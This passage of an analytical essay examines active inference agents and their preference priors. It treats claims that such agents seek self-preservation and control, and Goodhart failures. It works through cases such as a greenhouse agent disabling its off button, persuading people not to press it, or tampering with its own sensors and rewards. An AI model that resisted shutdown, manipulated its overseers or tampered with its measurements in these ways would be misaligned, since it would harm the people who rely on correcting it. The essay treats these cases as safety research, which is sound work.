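| Objective | Chance in the world, perfect sensor | Known state, noisy sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Minus expected ln P*(o) | 0.545 and 0.127 | 0.545 and 0.127 |
| G with preferences over observations | 0.044 and 0.071 | 0.545 and 0.127 |
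| Free energy of the expected future | 0.044 and 0.071 | 0.044 and 0.071 |

Putting the preferences on states instead of observations changes the picture again. Millidge and colleagues call the two ways of writing G mathematically equivalent. Champion and colleagues find that this does not hold in general. When the preferred observations follow from the preferred states, the four common formulas for G fall into two pairs:

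- Risk over observations plus ambiguity always equals minus the information gain minus the expected ln P*(o).
- Risk over states plus ambiguity always equals minus the entropy of the predicted states minus the expected log of the preferred joint distribution over states and observations.

The second pair of formulas never gives a lower value than the first. The gap measures how far the agent's beliefs about the state after an observation would differ from the beliefs that P* implies for the same observation. With a perfect sensor, all four formulas agree. Champion and colleagues also discuss a derivation by Friston and others that makes the formulas agree, but it applies to systems with almost no random fluctuations, where there is no ambiguity.

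Champion and colleagues leave open whether agents that minimise different versions of G would behave differently. A small example shows that they can. Suppose P* gives a warm greenhouse a probability of 0.9, and the thermometer is right eight times in ten, whether the greenhouse is warm or cold. The matching preference for a "warm" reading is then 0.74. One plan makes the greenhouse warm with a probability of 80% and the other with 99%. The ambiguity is the same for both plans, so they differ only in risk. The risk over states is 0.044 for the 80% plan and 0.071 for the 99% plan, as before. The risk over observations is 0.0089 for the 80% plan and 0.0080 for the 99% plan. An agent minimising the state version therefore picks the less reliable plan, while one minimising the observation version picks the more reliable plan, although both start from the same preferences. Sensor noise shrinks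 both the penalty for missing the target and the credit for spreading probability across outcomes, and in this case it shrinks the credit slightly more.

The claim that P* is a utility function in other notation is right about hard priors, within the conditions that Da Costa and colleagues set. It is also right about soft priors over observations when the only randomness is sensor noise. It is wrong about soft priors when the world itself is random and the agent can see the results clearly, because the agent then values uncertainty for its own sake. One could still call such an agent a utility maximiser if its utility may depend on its own predictions as well as on what happens. But a utility function of that kind can describe almost any behaviour, and the usual theorems about expected utility don't apply to it.

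### Whether a prediction that never changes is a desire

Philosophers have argued over the similar question of whether a "prediction" that no evidence can change is really a desire. A common way to tell beliefs from desires goes back to an example in Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list doesn't match the basket, the shopper should change what is in the basket, but if the detective's record doesn't match, the detective should correct the record. Beliefs are like the record, since they are supposed to fit the world, and desires are like the list.

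By this test, the P* of a standard active inference agent is a desire, because the agent changes the greenhouse to fit P* rather than changing P* to fit the greenhouse.

In *What Do Predictive Coders Want?* (2018), Colin Klein argued that theories which explain the mind purely through prediction have serious trouble explaining motivation. He found that the solutions proposed within such theories either failed to fit the evidence or required too much computation. A defender can say that some predictions, such as the prediction of being fed, don't change in response to evidence, but a sceptic will answer that such predictions are just desires under a new name.

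In *Active Inference Models Do Not Contradict Folk Psychology*, Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) largely accept the sceptic's description but don't think it counts against the theory. They argue that active inference models of decisions contain terms that encode what an agent desires and how strongly, even though these terms are formally called priors. They think models of motor control, by contrast, need not contain anything that corresponds to a desire.

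Treating P* as a belief also creates a practical problem. Suppose the greenhouse agent believed, before looking, that the greenhouse was warm with probability 0.999. Its thermometer, which is right nine times in ten, then shows "cold". By Bayes' rule, the agent should still be 99.1% confident that the greenhouse is warm, so it would conclude that the thermometer was wrong and leave the stove unlit. Millidge and colleagues make the general point that an agent whose only model is biased towards its goals has no obvious way to make accurate inferences. They solve this by giving the agent an accurate model for forecasting and a separate, biased copy that represents what it wants.

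However, resistance to evidence doesn't by itself make something a desire. Someone can hold an unshakeable belief in ghosts without wanting ghosts to exist. How the agent uses the distribution matters more. If P* ranks plans and doesn't influence forecasts, it works as a desire, and its logarithm can be read as a utility, with the reservations about entropy above.

The distinction is less clear when an agent learns its preferences from what it observes. Torresan and colleagues mention designs in which P* has a Dirichlet prior, so in the simplest case the agent keeps a running count of each outcome. Suppose the count starts at eight warm nights and two cold ones, which gives a preferred probability of 0.8 for warmth. If the stove then fails for ten nights and the agent counts each night as cold, the preferred probability of warmth falls to 0.4, and the agent comes to favour cold nights.

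An agent that only minimises surprise uses a single model as both forecast and goal. The logarithm of that model assigns a number to each outcome, and one can call those numbers utilities, but they change as the agent learns. For example, every cold night the agent learns from makes another cold night more desirable to it.

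## The view that self-preservation and control are built into such agents

On the two views so far, the designer chooses P*, so it could favour warm greenhouses, paperclips or anything else. A third view holds that physics already determines much of what P* contains. Omohundro and Bostrom argued that goal-seeking systems in general would find survival useful. On this third view, a free-energy minimiser's preferences are about survival itself, and it survives by controlling its surroundings.

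*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) illustrates the standard argument with a line from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". A robot that wants to survive only to fetch the coffee has no reason to survive once the coffee has arrived, but if survival is part of P*, the robot has a reason to survive whatever its errand.

### Persisting as a kind of inference

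The free energy principle is Friston's account of what a thing must do to persist. It starts from a boundary, called a Markov blanket, between a thing's inside and outside, which affect each other only through that boundary. A living body constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, yet it keeps returning to the same narrow range of states, a condition that physicists call a nonequilibrium steady state. Years of readings of a healthy person's temperature would cluster around 37°C, forming a probability distribution called the steady-state density. Under this distribution, a reading of 37°C has low surprise and one of 30°C has high surprise. Because the body tends to move from improbable states back to probable ones, one can describe it as reducing its surprise.

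In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) informally describe self-evidencing as "anything that exists is actively seeking evidence for its existence". *Self-Evidencing Through Hierarchical Gradient Decomposition* (2025) calls minimising free energy a physical necessity for anything that persists as a distinguishable entity.

Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) makes the link to goals by identifying the steady-state density with the prior preferences. P* then gives high probability to the states that a thing occupies while it continues to exist. A fish, for example, "prefers" water to dry land.

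### Leventov's argument

In 2022 Roman Leventov, who writes about AI alignment, applied this idea to artificial agents in an argument about G. An active inference agent protects itself from surprises by predicting accurately and moving to an environment that is both predictable and preferred. The theory doesn't fix how far ahead the agent plans, and Leventov takes the natural horizon to be its whole lifetime, which may be endless for a machine. Over an endless future the sum of G is infinite, but the agent can still make progress by learning to plan further ahead and carry out its plans more reliably. Leventov therefore equated minimising G with instrumental convergence. In *The two conceptions of Active Inference*, he separates active inference as a way to build agents from active inference as a theory of what agents are, and writes that the theory "exactly equals instrumental convergence".

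This view seems too strong. An agent that plans one night ahead gains nothing from abilities that only become useful next year. The sum over an endless future need not be infinite either, since an agent that observes its state directly and matches a soft prior every night adds zero each night. A long-lived agent with an unmet goal does benefit from competence, but so do reward maximisers in the same position, and the benefit comes from planning, not from free energy. Benefiting from competence is also not the same as having a drive to survive. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that even for ordinary agents, getting from instrumental convergence to resisting shutdown requires substantial extra assumptions, because an agent may have other goals, such as respecting people's preferences, that conflict with self-preservation.

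Leventov also worried about what an agent believes about itself. Suppose designers give an AI a P* that encodes human values, and the AI also holds the prior "I am a free-energy-minimising agent". Leventov thought the AI might in some situations favour this prior over those values. Leaving the prior out might not help, because a sufficiently intelligent system would probably form the belief after reading the literature.

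This can happen only if a belief becomes a preference. In the standard design, what the agent reads changes its predictive model but not P*, so it can learn that it minimises free energy without preferring to do so, much as a person can learn that they are left-handed without wanting to be. The worry is stronger if the agent learns P* through the same inference as its other beliefs. Leventov notes that one form of the theory assumes this. Even then, the prior gives little guidance, because an agent that pursues human values by minimising G already satisfies it. A conflict arises only if the agent takes the prior to mean that it must remain such an agent, and therefore must keep running. Leventov was unsure whether the same prior has any non-trivial content in humans.

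### Curiosity and empowerment

Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, tries to derive the familiar instrumental goals from two drives. Curiosity leads an agent to situations that its model predicts badly, so that it can improve the model. Empowerment measures how much the agent's actions determine what happens next:

empowerment = max over ways of choosing actions of [ entropy of future state − entropy of future state given the actions ].

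Suppose an agent stands in a hall with four doors, each of which reliably opens onto a different room. Its empowerment is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. If each door instead leads to one of the four rooms at random, its empowerment is zero, because the choice of door doesn't affect where the agent ends up. An agent that is switched off also has zero empowerment, so an agent that maximises empowerment has a reason to avoid shutdown, whatever its other goals.

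Kapelko goes through six classical instrumental goals and assigns each to one or both drives:

| Instrumental goal | Drive that accounts for it |
|---|---|
| Freedom from interference | Empowerment |
| Acquiring resources | Empowerment |
| Improving itself | Either drive alone |
| Perfecting its technology | Either drive alone |
| Not fooling itself with counterfeit utility | Either drive alone |
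| Self-preservation | Both drives together |

Kapelko calls the match empirical, but it is based on judgement rather than an experiment. Kapelko concedes that nobody has a precise list of instrumental goals and that the paper's definition of agency "rests on rather weak formal grounds".

The larger difficulty is that Kapelko adds empowerment to the objective rather than deriving it from free energy. The proposed loss is a weighted sum of curiosity, empowerment and a term for any other goals the system has picked up. As printed, the system minimises this sum, so the weight on empowerment would have to be negative for the system to seek it. G has no empowerment term. Its information gain measures how much observations reveal about the world, while empowerment measures how much actions change the world. An astronomer can learn a great deal about stars without moving any of them. G also gives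 no credit for outcomes the agent could have brought about but didn't.

So the table shows that an agent built to seek control will have the goals that go with control, which is close to true by definition. An agent that minimises only G may still want spare stoves as insurance, but the ordinary instrumental argument explains that, and the formal theorems on power are meant to make that argument precise.

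Kapelko also argues that such agents could appear in training without anyone designing them. Their objectives make up a tiny share of all possible ones, but they are smooth, and neural networks approximate smooth functions efficiently. At most this shows that a network could represent such an objective compactly, not that training would lead the network to pursue it.

### From describing things to designing them

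Friston's 2019 paper takes a step he calls a "pragmatic move". A physicist starts with how a thing behaves and works out its steady-state density, P*. An engineer starts with P* and uses expected free energy to work out behaviour that leads to it. The physicist's P* summarises what the thing does, so the thing can hardly fail to act on its "preferences". The engineer's P* is an input, and the mathematics doesn't require it to describe a thing that stays switched on.

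*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* describes an agent's preferences in two ways. In its derivation from physics, they are the probabilities of future paths given the agent's history, averaged over the actions it might take. By this definition, a lamp that always switches itself off after ten minutes prefers to be off after ten minutes. In the paper's advice to engineers, however, the user specifies the preferences.

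A machine can also persist without running. An unplugged computer still has a boundary and can sit on a shelf for decades. Leventov grants that the free energy principle applies even to rocks, whose temperature counts as an "inference" about the temperature outside. If a rock does everything the principle requires, so does a machine that is off. Even if "existing" meant "running", the principle would describe machines that keep running without implying that any particular new machine will keep running.

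Kulveit told Filan that the basic framework has no built-in drive to do anything evolutionarily useful. In his account, evolution gave living things such drives through fixed priors on a few simple matters, such as food, mating and bodily integrity, and people learn the rest. Someone who has learned that they usually wear a sweater at 10°C predicts wearing one when they go out in that weather, and this prediction works as a goal. A machine could likewise acquire survival-related goals by learning that its fixed priors come true only while it is running, but that depends on what its designers put in those priors.

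### Byrnes's critique and the replies

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a more general objection in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (last revised June 2026). He calls the principle an unfalsifiable tautology, and notes that its proponents accept this. Anything that follows from it already follows from the premise that a thing maintains itself and keeps its body intact. He therefore tests any claim that the principle implies some behaviour by looking for a very simple thing that maintains itself without behaving that way. An organism in a perfectly uniform environment could survive without learning anything, so the principle can't imply that organisms learn. By the same test, it doesn't imply power-seeking, since that organism wouldn't need to gather reserves or extend its control either.

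Byrnes also doubts that the principle helps predict what a particular system will do. He asks what happens when a thermostat's spring sticks, or when a heater comes on only if two thermostats agree. He argues that someone who thinks of the thermostat as feedback control can answer quickly, while someone who thinks of it as predicting a constant temperature will struggle.

One commenter replied that Hamiltonian mechanics, a general formulation of physics, is nearly a tautology too, and applies to both atoms and stars. Byrnes answered that physicists keep encountering Hamiltonian mechanics when they solve practical problems, whereas he has never needed the free energy principle. He added that nobody would say Hamiltonian mechanics implies that stars burn hydrogen, because that is a specific fact that might have been false.

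Another reply, which a later commenter attributes to Jeff Beck, defends the principle as an attempt to define an agent. Set theory once rested on an idea of a set that seemed obvious until Russell's paradox showed it was inconsistent, and everyday ideas about belief and agency might be inconsistent too. This is a fair reason to study the principle, but a definition of agents doesn't determine their goals. The discussion also includes a proposal to use the framework for safety. Designers would record how often people take different actions and get different outcomes, then train an agent to match both. They could then ask for better outcomes while keeping the distribution of actions fixed, to rule out drastic measures. Byrnes objected that most human actions, such as deciding what to think about, are invisible, and that an AI that invents things will produce outcomes with no human record to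 match.

Leventov's reply concedes the most. He agrees that the free energy principle is a tautology but denies that active inference is one, because it also assumes that the agent has beliefs about the future and chooses actions to minimise G relative to them. He came to regard active inference as inspired by the principle rather than derived from it, with the source of the agent's preferences left unexplained. In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, he still finds none of Byrnes's criticisms both valid and strong, and compares active inference to Newtonian mechanics, which is useful despite its limits.

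If the preferences come from outside the theory, the theory can't guarantee that they include survival. Byrnes asked for an example of something that maintains itself but isn't an active inference agent, and suggested a room with a thermostat and a heater. Leventov held that this is also an active inference agent, with a preferred distribution over room temperatures, though he thought this an unhelpful way to think about it. But a thermostat doesn't resist being unplugged or stockpile fuel, so if it is an active inference agent, active inference can't be the same thing as instrumental convergence. One could reply that a thermostat is too simple to plan, but that would mean the instrumental goals come from planning.

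### The probability of being off

An engineer who builds such an agent has to choose the probability P* assigns to shutdown. Suppose the agent observes its state directly, so that G is risk alone, and consider only whether it is running or off. If a plan might leave the agent off, the KL divergence compares the chance of that with P*(off), which must be above zero for G to stay finite. Kapelko notes that in practice programmers avoid such infinities by adding a small constant inside the logarithm. That constant also sets how strongly the agent avoids shutdown.

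| P*(off) | KL if certainly off | KL if certainly running |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 6.91 |

With the value in the first row, a programmer's technical fix is as bad for the agent as two cold nights under the hard greenhouse prior. At 0.5, the agent ranks running and being off equally, but prefers a coin toss between them to having either for certain. At 0.999, it tries to get switched off. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) discusses AIs that aim to be switched off, including designs in which an AI that breaks out of its inner sandbox immediately gains access to its off switch.

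An agent that aims to shut down can also end up staying on. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes a learner whose task is to shut down, but which gets proxy reward for each step towards shutdown and so may stay on to keep collecting it. A P* that assigns probability 0.5 to standing at the switch and 0.5 to being off would have a similar effect, because waiting at the switch would score as highly as pressing it. Using a separate P* for each time step, with the last one concentrated on being off, avoids this.

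Most designers would want an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button and otherwise keeps working. A designer might have P* assign probability 0.9 to "not pressed and running", 0.098 to "pressed and off" and 0.001 to each of the other two combinations. Suppose people would press the button half the time. Obeying it scores 0.52 nats and ignoring it scores 2.81, and lower is better, so the agent obeys. But if the agent can disable the button so that nobody ever presses it, it scores 0.11. This is better because P* covers the button as well as the response, and gives a press a probability of only 0.099.

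The designer can remove this incentive by raising the preferred chance of a press to one half, with 0.499 on each of the two intended combinations. Obeying then scores 0.002 and disabling the button scores 0.70. But if people later want to press the button nine times in ten, obeying scores 0.37, and the agent could lower that score by talking some of them out of it. The designer could instead score only how the agent responds to the button, not how often people press it, but that would no longer be the standard risk term.

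The effect of leaving "off" out of the outcomes depends on how the agent handles futures in which it isn't running. If it scores only the futures in which it is still running, it becomes careless, because a plan that warms the greenhouse but has a 50% chance of burning out the agent's circuits scores the same as a plan that warms it safely. If P* covers only the greenhouse and the agent predicts the temperature whether or not it is running, shutdown matters through its effect on the temperature. When nobody else will light the stove, each night after shutdown adds a penalty of 6.9 nats under the hard prior, which gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown that it doesn't have if the grower will take over.

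*Existential Indifference* (2026) proposes a related constraint that stops a system from treating its own existence as a variable in its instrumental reasoning. The constraint would also have to cover indirect descriptions of the system's existence. A greenhouse agent that can't predict what happens if it is off might still predict what happens if the stove goes unlit, and so keep the grower away from the switch.

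## Does matching a target distribution prevent over-optimisation of a proxy?

A greenhouse agent that keeps the grower away from the off switch scores well under its preference prior, P*, but serves the person who wrote P* badly. Goodhart's law concerns such gaps between a proxy and what it stands for. A preference prior is usually a proxy, because the outcomes it covers usually stand in for something else. Here, the grower wants healthy plants, but P* covers a thermometer reading. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of the law, and a target distribution helps with some much more than with others. Except where another version of G is used, the figures below are for the risk term alone, in nats.

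### A light that should be green nine times in ten

In causal Goodhart, intervening on a system breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. Suppose a panel light shows green when the greenhouse heater works. The heater has broken, and the target distribution P* gives a green light a probability of 0.9. The agent can repair the heater, which will then work on 80% of checks. It can also wire the light to stay green, or connect the light to a random circuit that turns it green on 90% of checks. The heater stays broken under both wiring plans.

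| Plan | Chance of green | KL from a soft prior (0.9 green) | KL from a hard prior (0.999 green) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the heater | 80% | 0.044 | 0.88 |
| Force the light green | 100% | 0.105 | 0.001 |
| Connect the random circuit | 90% | 0 | 0.37 |

Both an agent that earns a point for every green check and the agent with the hard prior would force the light green. The soft prior deters this crude tampering, because a light that never turns red is further from P* than a real repair. But the random circuit scores zero, and no repair can score better. Choosing a different P* doesn't help. If the designer knew that a repair could make the light green 80% of the time and set the target to 0.8, the repair would also score zero, but so would a circuit tuned to 80%. The risk term depends only on how often the light is green, so an agent that can produce any frequency can always match the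 target by tampering.

Matching the target can even make a good result worse. If a repair made the light green on 99% of checks, the agent would improve its score by turning one in eleven of those green checks red, which would lower the share of green checks to 90%.

The agent favours tampering more strongly when it plans for more checks. Over one check, the softmax gives the random circuit a probability of 0.35, the repair 0.33 and the forced light 0.32. Over 100 checks, it gives the random circuit 0.988.

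Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of intervention metric manipulation, and compare it to a teacher changing students' grades. They note that causal Goodhart requires neither uncertainty nor misunderstanding. The agent may know that the heater is broken.

The full G changes the ranking if the preferences concern observations and the agent treats the light as a sensor for the heater. A light on a random circuit provides no information about the heater, so the agent gets no credit for the spread of colours. G is then 0.325 for the random circuit, 0.105 for the forced light and 0.044 for the repair, so the agent repairs the heater. The agent can easily get around this protection. If the wind blows from the west on 90% of checks, the agent can connect the light to a weather vane. The colour then provides information about the world, and G falls to zero if the agent's model includes the wind.

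A better defence is to define P* over several readings jointly. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.88 to "green and warm", 0.08 to "red and cold" and 0.02 to each mismatch. If the light and the thermometer both follow the heater, the repair then scores 0.107. The random circuit scores 3.45, because the light is usually green while the greenhouse is cold. To score zero again, the agent would have to falsify both readings so that they agree. Each extra reading makes tampering harder, though an agent that controls all its inputs can still do it.

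### Tampering with one's own senses

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied the extreme case with a hypothetical "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent. The agent can program the box to replace any observation with another. They considered idealised agents that learn by weighing every computable explanation of what they observe, and asked which would use the box.

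A reinforcement learner would set its reward to the maximum, at the latest once the probability it assigned to having such a box exceeded 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects without the box. If r is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. An agent with a goal defined over observations would program the box to show it the shortest sequence that counts as success, provided this was quicker than succeeding without the box. An agent that tries to predict its inputs correctly would also use the box. The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge, because it can't learn anything about the outside world from observations it has written itself. Ring and Orseau offer these results as arguments rather than rigorous theorems.

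An active inference agent with preferences over observations combines the goal-seeker with the knowledge-seeker. Suppose it has the hard prior for a green light and can either repair the heater or use the box to see green forever. The box has an advantage of 0.88 nats per check, so the agent will choose the repair only if it expects to learn more than that from each check. It may choose the repair at first, but the novelty terms shrink as it learns, while the box's advantage stays the same.

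An agent with such a box does not necessarily become harmless either. Ring and Orseau argue that if the environment can also alter the agent's code, a reinforcement learner that controls its own reward behaves, under reasonable conditions, like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

People face a version of this problem too. A person has access only to internal signals of being fed or respected, and could satisfy those signals without being either. According to active inference, people survive because evolution gave them fixed priors. One objection is that people are often unsure what they want, whereas the standard models use fixed preferences over observations. Letting those preferences adapt freely would not solve this, as the agent that learned to favour cold nights shows.

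One proposed remedy is to give the agent conflicting preferences. For example, someone who wants to feel successful may avoid applying to a demanding university, since a rejection would hurt. If they also want to look brave to a friend, they may apply and end up more successful. The proposed agent has several sets of priors and draws one at random each time it acts, which hedges against any one set being a bad guide.

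Critics of this proposal reply that only the deepest priors need to be fixed, as in Kulveit's account. In a model with many layers, expectations that change slowly work more like preferences, and those that change quickly work more like beliefs. Another reply is that people often do settle for the feeling of success, and that they refuse to only when they want the success to be real.

The greenhouse example shows a limit of the remedy. An agent that draws one preference at a time can tamper with the light when it draws the preference for green and with the thermometer when it draws the preference for warmth, whereas an agent that must satisfy both at once has to make the two kinds of tampering consistent with each other. The university applicant benefits mostly because the friend's opinion is harder to fake than a feeling, which would still help if both preferences always applied.

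### Preferences over hidden states

A designer can also define P* over the heater instead of the light. If P* gives a working heater a probability of 0.9, each wiring plan has a risk of 2.30 nats, because the agent is certain that the heater will be broken. The repair still has a risk of 0.044 nats. An agent that understands what the wire does has no reason to fool itself, because it judges the plan by its present beliefs, not by what it will believe after looking at the light.

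*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends the same approach for agents with utility functions. "Wireheading" means stimulating one's own reward signal directly, and a model-based utility function assigns value to the agent's model of the world instead of to the agent's inputs. The paper accepts that this requires an accurate model, but argues that an agent with a bad model will have simpler and worse problems than wireheading, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves.

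However, some errors in a model still lead the agent to tamper. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the heater is broken, believes the light is right 99 times in 100, and doesn't know that its latest adjustment has left the light stuck on green. After one green check, Bayes' rule makes it 92% confident that the heater works. After two, it is 99.9% confident and stops attempting repairs. If it also uses these beliefs to learn the effects of its actions, it will conclude that such an adjustment repairs heaters. It will then tamper with lights while believing that it is repairing heaters, and its predicted risk will be low each time.

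The ambiguity term doesn't prevent this, because the colour of a light stuck on green is perfectly predictable given the heater's state, even though it carries no information about that state.

Learned models raise a further difficulty, because a neural network has no variable labelled "the heater works". The designer has to find one that tracks whether it does, usually using examples. If someone labelled those examples by looking at the light, the variable may represent the light instead.

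### Choosing for error

Regressional Goodhart can occur without tampering, because selecting for high readings also selects for error. Suppose the temperatures of the beds in a greenhouse have a standard deviation of 1°C, and the thermometers' errors have the same standard deviation. The highest of a hundred readings will be about 3.5°C above average, but that bed will on average be only 1.8°C warmer than the others.

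Now suppose the grower wants a bed 1° warmer than average, and P* is a bell curve centred on a reading of +1°. The agent picks a bed with that reading, whose expected true warmth is +0.5°. The expected error has fallen from 1.8° to 0.5°, but that is still half of the reading. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as the easiest to beat, because an agent can correct for it with Bayes' rule. If P* were defined over true warmth instead, and the agent had an accurate estimate of the thermometers' error, it would pick a bed with a reading of +2°.

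Correcting the readings doesn't correct errors in P*. If the designer took the 0.9 from a record of 18 warm nights out of 20, its standard error is about 0.07, so a true figure of 0.83 or 0.97 would not be surprising. The agent still treats the 0.9 as exact.

### Errors with heavy tails

The damage done by selection depends on how often very large errors occur. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analysed a measure that equals the goal plus an error. They found only a very weak form of Goodhart's law when the errors are normally distributed. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, then among the highest values of the measure, higher values go with worse results.

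*Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, examines whether the KL penalty used in training chatbots protects against such errors. In their model, the reward is the true utility plus an error, and the penalty is the KL divergence from the base policy, which is the chatbot before this training. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. They prove that for any heavy-tailed reference distribution, some other distribution has an arbitrarily small KL divergence from it and an arbitrarily high mean.

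The proof shifts a small amount of probability to very high rewards. Suppose the base policy's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for t above 1. Raising the probability of a reward above one million to 1 in 100,000 increases the average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the probability of exceeding t were e^(−t) instead, the same change would increase the average by about 10, with a KL divergence of about 10 nats. In the heavy-tailed case, a chatbot can therefore get an enormous average reward from very rare, very large errors in the reward, while its behaviour hardly changes and its true utility is no better than before.

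If the true utility and the error are light-tailed and independent, and the true utility has no upper limit, then the true utility of the best policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens. This can fail if the error depends on the true utility. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives an example in which errors are normally distributed but occur only when the true utility lies between −1 and 1. Selecting for higher and higher proxy scores then picks outcomes whose average true utility never rises much above 1, because a large error is more likely than a large true utility.

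The paper also tested two public reward models. Most of the reward samples looked light-tailed, but Starling 7B's scores for random text were ambiguous. An automated search for text that Starling scored highly found nothing that would raise the average reward much. Using the best result 1% of the time would take 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average by less than 0.03. Yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that true performance falls if training moves a model too far from its starting point. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that the errors in their reward models depended on the true utility.

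Only part of this applies to P*. In the theorem, a reward is traded off against a penalty for departing from the base policy. An agent that minimises risk alone has no separate reward for departing from P*, and any departure, however small the penalty, makes its score worse. So it has no incentive to seek out the huge errors that the chatbot exploits.

But the result about heavy-tailed reference distributions also applies to P*, so a small divergence from P* may guarantee very little. Suppose P* covers the litres of water the greenhouse uses each night, and gives a probability of 1/t³ to using more than t litres. A plan that uses over a million litres on one night in 100,000 then has a risk of only 0.0003 nats. The agent would choose this plan over a perfect match if it offered 0.001 nats of novelty. If P* were bell-shaped instead, a divergence of 0.0003 nats couldn't shift the average by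 more than about 0.02 standard deviations. Designers who define P* over a quantity with no natural limit therefore have a reason to give P* thin tails.

A designer can build the target from a reward, as Korbak and colleagues do for chatbots. But if the reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, the weights exp(r/β) add up to infinity, so no target distribution exists, as with the agent with unlimited paperclips.

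Planners that condition on success can also over-optimise a proxy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the error in a score is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value approaches its original level as the planner conditions on ever higher scores.

### Leaving the familiar range

A target distribution helps most against extremal Goodhart. A maximiser of warmth will push the temperature high enough to kill the plants, while an agent with a P* centred on 25°C has no reason to. *Embedded Agency* notes that typical outputs avoid this variant, and that optimising too hard leads away from what is typical. A P* copied from the records of healthy greenhouses puts most of its probability on typical temperatures.

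But the target constrains only the temperature. Holding 25°C through a hard winter might mean sealing the vents for weeks, which would keep the temperature within its familiar range while pushing humidity and air quality far outside theirs. A mild target also doesn't guarantee mild methods. An agent whose repaired light is green 80% of the time is still 0.044 nats per check away from its target of 90%. Over 10,000 checks this adds up to 444 nats, which could outweigh a great deal of risk elsewhere in P*.

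Covering more variables helps here too, but P* quickly becomes very large. Over every combination of 30 yes-or-no features, it has more than a billion entries. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a related theorem about reward. In their model, an agent knows its environment completely and maximises a proxy reward that depends only on outcomes. Their first baseline is the best result achievable by acting without any information, like a robot with an untrained network that falls over and lies still. Their second is the result when a highly capable agent maximises a reward function unrelated to what the designer wants. They expect the second to be far worse, and define a catastrophe as a result below some threshold between the two.

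Under the conditions they set out, avoiding catastrophe would require a proxy containing an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. Simple or random behaviour is safe under these conditions, so the danger comes from competence. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes.

A preference prior is also a fixed objective over outcomes, and the designer has to supply the information in it. But the proof is about agents that maximise expected reward, so it covers P* agents only insofar as hard priors make them behave that way. An agent with a soft P* copied from ordinary life aims for ordinary outcomes in the variables P* covers, but P* doesn't constrain the others. Whether that is safe depends on how much harm the agent can do through those other variables, and a more capable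 agent has more ways to use them.

### Planners that exploit their own world models

All of this assumes that the agent can predict what its plans will do. An agent that selects plans by their predicted match with P* also favours plans whose match it overestimates. Suppose each of a thousand plans would leave the world 0.1 nats from P*, and the agent's estimates of this distance have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. The plan that looks best will appear to leave the world about 0.035 nats from P*, but the actual distance will be 0.1, as with the other plans.

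In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in planners that steer towards a goal state. These planners start with a random sequence of actions and predict the final state. They then calculate which small changes to the actions would bring that prediction closer to the goal, make those changes and repeat. The researchers compared the predicted distance from the goal with the true distance, measured by running the same actions in a simulator. On 50 new maze tasks, the predicted distance fell during planning but the true distance did not, so the gap grew.

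Another method, which samples many action sequences and searches further around the best ones, showed practically no gap with the same world model. Agrawal and colleagues suggest two reasons. Following the gradient may lead to states absent from the model's training data. The predicted distance may also be a jagged function of the actions, with many local minima where the planner gets stuck.

They tested a remedy for each problem. For the unfamiliar states, they ran the planner's action sequences in the simulator and trained the model on the results. For the false low points, they used adversarial training. They slightly altered the states and actions in the training data, in whatever direction made the model's predictions worst, and trained the model to predict correctly despite the changes. The table gives the success rates on four simulated tasks.

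| Task | Gradient planner, original model | Trained on the planner's own sequences | Adversarial training | Sampling planner, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block (PushT) | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Getting past a wall (Wall) | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Maze (PointMaze) | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Reaching with an arm (Reacher) | 42% | not tested | 76% | 66% |

Showing the model where its predictions had failed helped only in the maze, and it didn't close the gap between predicted and true distance. Adversarial training narrowed the gap and smoothed out many of the false low points. After this training, the gradient planner matched or beat the sampling planner on all four tasks in about a tenth of the time. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that more data and computing power won't be enough to make gradient planning work.

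The planner reached a low distance in its model without reaching the goal, even though the goals in these experiments were correct and the distance to a goal can't fall below zero. The experiments tested planners with a single goal state and did not include soft priors. But a soft prior would not obviously prevent the problem, because the agent uses the same predictions to calculate the KL divergence.

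Maier, Maier and David (2025) extend the point to all trained systems in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that a trained model almost never fully satisfies its objective, because its network can't represent every function, its data are finite and its training stops short of the best solution. All three problems would affect an active inference agent built from neural networks. They want to limit how far developers optimise general-purpose AI, because nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm. They also argue that severe Goodhart failure is plausibly the default, but this claim is less secure, because not knowing what form an error takes is no evidence that it takes the worst form.

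### Different targets for the same goal

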